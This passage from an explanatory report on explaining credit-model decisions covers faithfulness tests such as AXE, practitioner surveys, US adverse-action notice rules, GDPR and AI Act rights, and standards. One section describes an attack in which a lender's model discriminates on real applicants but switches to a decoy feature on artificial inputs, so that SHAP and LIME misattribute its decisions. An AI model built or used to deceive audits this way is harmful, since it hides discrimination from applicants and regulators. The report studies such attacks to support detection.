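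Prediction also can't distinguish between explanations that agree on all the test cases. In the bank's files, for example, "refuse if income is low" and "refuse if the history is short" predict the same decisions. An explanation that predicts well may therefore still give the wrong reason, and the test's ability to detect this is limited by how varied its inputs are.

### Telling similar models apart

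Rawal and colleagues want explanations to show how equally good models differ, so they think a good test should give its best scores to different explanations when the models work differently. They find that some tests can't do this, including ones that use a linear model's coefficients as the correct answer but compare only signs and rankings. Such a test scores explanations the same way whether the coefficients of two features are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3, even though the relative size of the coefficients has changed.

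They also argue that a test should ignore how the model behaves on artificial inputs, because a dishonest provider can exploit them. SHAP and LIME query the model on such inputs. Slack and colleagues devised an attack in which a lender's model discriminates between real applicants but switches to a harmless decoy feature when an input looks artificial, so SHAP and LIME attribute its decisions to the decoy.

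Their alternative, called AXE, uses only real data:

1. Take the features that an explanation ranks highest for an applicant.
2. Find the people in the data who are most similar to the applicant on those features alone.
3. Predict that the model treats the applicant as it treats most of those people.

AXE is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is right. Rawal and colleagues compared it with two tests that alter features. One measures how much the output moves when the named features change, and the other measures how little it moves when the rest change. They used ten manipulated models based on lending and crime data, and checked whether each test gave the better score to the explanation that named the feature behind the discrimination. The two feature-altering tests were wrong in three and seven of the ten cases, while AXE was wrong in none. For one credit model that favoured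 men, explanations that named sex scored 1.00 on AXE and ones that named the decoy scored 0.68.

That is a good result against a realistic kind of deception, though it comes from the team that designed AXE. The models used tabular data, and their decisions about real people depended on only one feature, so the experiment doesn't show how well AXE works when several features interact.

AXE can also give a high score to an unfaithful explanation, the kind of error it is meant to catch. In the bank's files, credit history perfectly predicts the decisions of the rule "refuse if income is low", so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named credit history, even though the rule never uses it. More generally, if two models make the same decisions for everyone in the data, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, however differently they work. Their decisions can differ only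 on inputs outside the data, which AXE ignores to protect against manipulation. The two versions of SHAP also differ in whether they use such inputs, and an auditor who suspects deception may reasonably choose differently from an applicant whose circumstances are unusual.

### How people check explanations in practice

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They report that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. User studies also appeared in 11% of the papers, possibly including some of the same ones. If these figures are right, at least 45% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining what their explanations were supposed to achieve. On Shanklin and colleagues'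 account, such a test may be precise, but readers would have to work out what claim it was testing.

The figures are approximate because the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes/no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, but with so small a sample, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the rarer answers. If the model had wrongly answered yes for 5% of the papers, nearly half of the reported 11% would be mistakes. It could also have missed definitions that were there. Still, the gap between 56% and 11% is large enough that some imbalance probably exists.

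Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular type, and its 24 users named 16 techniques. People most often chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (18) or because it was popular (16), while ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. This resembles the preference for Kernel SHAP in the earlier study.

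| How they dealt with checking | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| Ran sanity checks | 13 (38.2%) |
| Used quantitative metrics | 12 (35.3%) |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 (23.5%) |
| Ran user studies | 4 (11.8%) |

The most common check, comparing the explanation with expert knowledge, mainly tests plausibility. An expert would approve of an explanation that cited the tumour and reject one that cited the hospital's scanner, even if the model had relied on the scanner. When asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

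Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the methods had helped them at least moderately, though the survey was small and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer it. The 26 may be right, since an explanation that isn't fully faithful can still lead someone to a real fault in a model. But Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

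## What law and technical standards demand of an explanation

The law already requires lenders to give reasons, even though researchers haven't agreed on a test of faithfulness. American credit law has some of the most detailed rules. They date from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make lenders explain refusals.

### The principal reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a US lender that turns down a consumer must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The lender must either give its reasons or tell her she has a right to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The lender can't say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't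 meet its internal standards.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, fills in the details.

| Official interpretation | What it means for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" | The clerk can't say she would struggle with the repayments, since the model has no information about them |
| The lender may not leave out a principal reason | If income and history are both principal reasons, the bank can't name only income |
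| The lender must give the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear | If the move is a principal reason, the bank must name it, however odd it sounds |
| The lender need not say how or why a factor counted | "Length of residence" is enough for the recent move |
| No set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help | The bank could name all three facts |

The first three rules require a notice to be faithful to the model, even if the model is wrong about the world. But the fourth lets the bank leave out what the applicant most needs to know. A notice that read "income; length of credit history" would apparently comply, but she could still think improving either one would get her the loan.

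The rule doesn't define "principal". The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and both assume that the lender awards points for each factor, as a traditional scorecard does. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

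The two methods can disagree. For example, the additive loan model, 0.1 + 0.3L + 0.3H + 0.2M, refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Applicants with only a low income or only a short history just pass, with a score of 0.4.

| Points counting against | Low income | Short history | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
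| Average for people who only just passed | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Her excess over that average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Average for all applicants | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Her excess over that average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A lender may use either method, even though the first puts the recent move at the top of the list and the second puts it at the bottom.

The bank's actual model has interactions, so it doesn't assign separate points to each fact, and neither method applies to it directly. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results, but for a model with no points to compare, it is hard to say what the results should be similar to.

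### What regulators withdrew

The CFPB issued two circulars about this problem. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it made clear in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In the second circular, it told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if those reasons did not specifically and accurately match the real ones.

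Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The general reason given in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) was that the agency now had a policy of not issuing guidance. It did not dispute the documents' conclusions.

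In April 2026, federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models among the documents they rescinded. The CFPB also amended Regulation B that month. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three changes, in force since 21 July 2026, none of which concerns notices of refusal. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its statistical effect on a protected group.

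Lenders must still give accurate principal reasons, and the text of that duty makes no exception for complex models, but lenders have less official help in applying it to them. These notices also can't replace the effects test now that it has ended, because a correct notice to one applicant won't reveal a disparity that appears only across many applicants.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

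Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose reasons for a complex model, and the company later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues used it as a case study of what the law can settle. The procedure works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. For example, several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
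2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Convert the predicted probability of default, p, into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's log-odds and the reference's among the factors.
5. Name the k factors with the largest shares.

If k is fixed, this amounts to ranking every possible notice by the average share of the factors it names and sending the highest-ranked one. For the loan applicant, suppose the refusal score is the probability of default, the reference has none of the three facts, and the notice can give two reasons. In log-odds, the shares are 1.75 each for income and history and 0.90 for the move.

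| Reasons in the notice | Average share | Her score if she corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Income and history | 1.75 | 0.1 (approve) |
| Income and move | 1.32 | 0.7 (refuse) |
| History and move | 1.32 | 0.7 (refuse) |

The procedure picks the only pair that would get her the loan. Removing one fact at a time would do worse, because the move is the only fact that lowers her score when removed by itself. It would rank first, and income and history would tie for second with no effect. A notice listing the move and either income or history would point her towards changes that would still leave her refused.

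Shanklin and colleagues found good legal grounds for comparing the applicant with someone who meets the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short. One of the two official methods also uses people at or just above the passing score. The team therefore favours a reference near the cut-off. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their own illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

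In the loan table, every approved applicant scores 0.1, and comparing her with either kind of approved applicant produces the same notice. The requirement still counts against comparing her with a refused applicant who has only a short history, which would let the bank blame the refusal entirely on the move. The law doesn't strictly forbid such comparisons, since the other official method uses the average for all applicants.

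The law gives much less guidance on how to treat factors that act together. Ranking by Shapley values makes sense if a principal reason is one with a large share of responsibility for the gap, but the rule does not require that reading. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this ranking works badly. A short history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to history and utilisation, so a two-reason notice lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded an applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

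Ranking by the effect of each single correction isn't a general solution, as the loan applicant's case shows. It doesn't even give the most helpful pair in this example:

| Reasons in the notice | Method that chooses them | Fall in log-odds if she corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | Shapley values | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | One correction at a time | 4 |
| Missed payments and either history or utilisation | Neither | 7 |

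A lender could instead look for the pair with the largest combined effect, which would also give the right answer for the loan applicant. But it would have to leave out either history or utilisation, which matter equally, and the omitted factor might be the one with the error. Naming all four factors would avoid this and stay within the suggested limit. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement, but they conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what the applicant hears about first.

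### Meaningful information in European law

Under the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an explanation is part of a person's right to know how others use her data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about their significance and expected consequences. The right mainly concerns decisions that involve no real human judgement and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

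Lawyers long disagreed about whether EU data protection law required a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

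The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The person must be able to understand what happened to her data so that she can contest the decision, and even a perfectly faithful account can fail in law if nobody can use it. But the word "actually" means that a clear and convincing explanation must also be faithful to what was done with her data.

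The court suggested that a company could comply, for example, by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the loan applicant, a good version would be, "A higher income or a longer history alone would not have changed the decision, but both together would." The court didn't specify which variations a company has to report. If a bank reported only the first half of that sentence, the explanation would be true, but she would not know what to do.

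Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. That may not include the formula. National law can't replace this case-by-case judgement with a general rule against disclosing trade secrets.

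### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A loan applicant would therefore ask the bank, not the company that built its model.

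The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness, choose job candidates, and decide on public benefits. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are on the list but exempt from Article 86, and the creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the bank's model refuses people automatically, the GDPR gives the applicant a right to an explanation. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer makes the decision after seeing the model's score. The applicant could then ask what part the score played in the decision, and a description of the model wouldn't be enough to answer that.

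The original date of application was 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 may not have moved with those duties, because it is in a different chapter. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so an applicant who relied on it before December 2027 could expect a dispute about whether it applied yet.

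Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc methods could satisfy Article 86, because those methods can be uninformative about complex models. Their reading may be too strict, since the provision concerns one decision, not the model's behaviour towards other people. A statement of the kind the court suggested under the GDPR could be enough. Their doubt is more justified for attributions, because a bare list of Shapley values doesn't clearly state the main elements of the decision.

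### Standards without a pass mark

Laws don't set a score that an explanation must reach, and neither does the most relevant international standards document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO and IEC published in 2025. It describes what different groups, such as users and policymakers, may want from explanations, and gives guidance on which methods suit those aims at each stage of a system's life. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full international standard isn't yet possible.

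The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more abstract approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people it is for can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
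- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

The clerk's explanation that the applicant couldn't afford the repayments would satisfy NIST's first two principles but fail the third. The second principle corresponds to plausibility and the third to faithfulness, but the principles set no threshold for either, and nobody has to follow them.

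In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, an effect NIST's principles do not have. Those requirements concern how providers design and document high-risk systems. They do not include Article 86, so even a finished standard would not by itself determine what the bank must tell the applicant.

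### Open wording or a fixed metric

Words such as "principal" and "meaningful" leave lenders room to choose explanations that suit them. Hinns and colleagues show how hard it is to catch a lender that chooses counterfactual explanations this way. Even if an auditor can rerun the lender's program and get the same explanation, the lender may have withheld a better one.

If the law named a metric for explanations, a poor choice would make bad explanations official. If regulators required two-reason notices to have the best possible sufficiency, the test that keeps only the named facts, the loan applicant's notice would name her recent move and either her income or her history. She would still be refused after correcting both. The notice with the best comprehensiveness would name income and history, which suits her, but a metric for notices wouldn't suit an auditor who wants to know how the bank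 treats recent movers in general. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that a metric can be right only for a particular use, because the use determines what an explanation claims.

These arguments are compatible, because the first is about who makes the choice and when, and the second is about whether one choice can serve every purpose. Regulators could set different procedures for different uses, or require each lender to commit to its own before seeing any applicants and apply it to all of them. For credit notices, the lender would have to state how it groups features, which reference it uses, how it treats factors that act together and how it breaks ties. A lender could no longer switch from one official method to the other to keep something awkward out of a particular applicant's notice.

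A procedure fixed in advance can still be a poor one. If the bank grouped income and history into a single factor called "financial record", that factor would account for 0.7 of the 0.8 gap in the applicant's score, and the move would account for 0.1. A two-reason notice would name "financial record" and "length of residence" for every applicant like her, and none of them would learn that the first reason covers two separate problems. Because the grouping would be on record, a regulator could object that "financial record" isn't as specific as the rule requires, without showing that the bank meant to hide anything.
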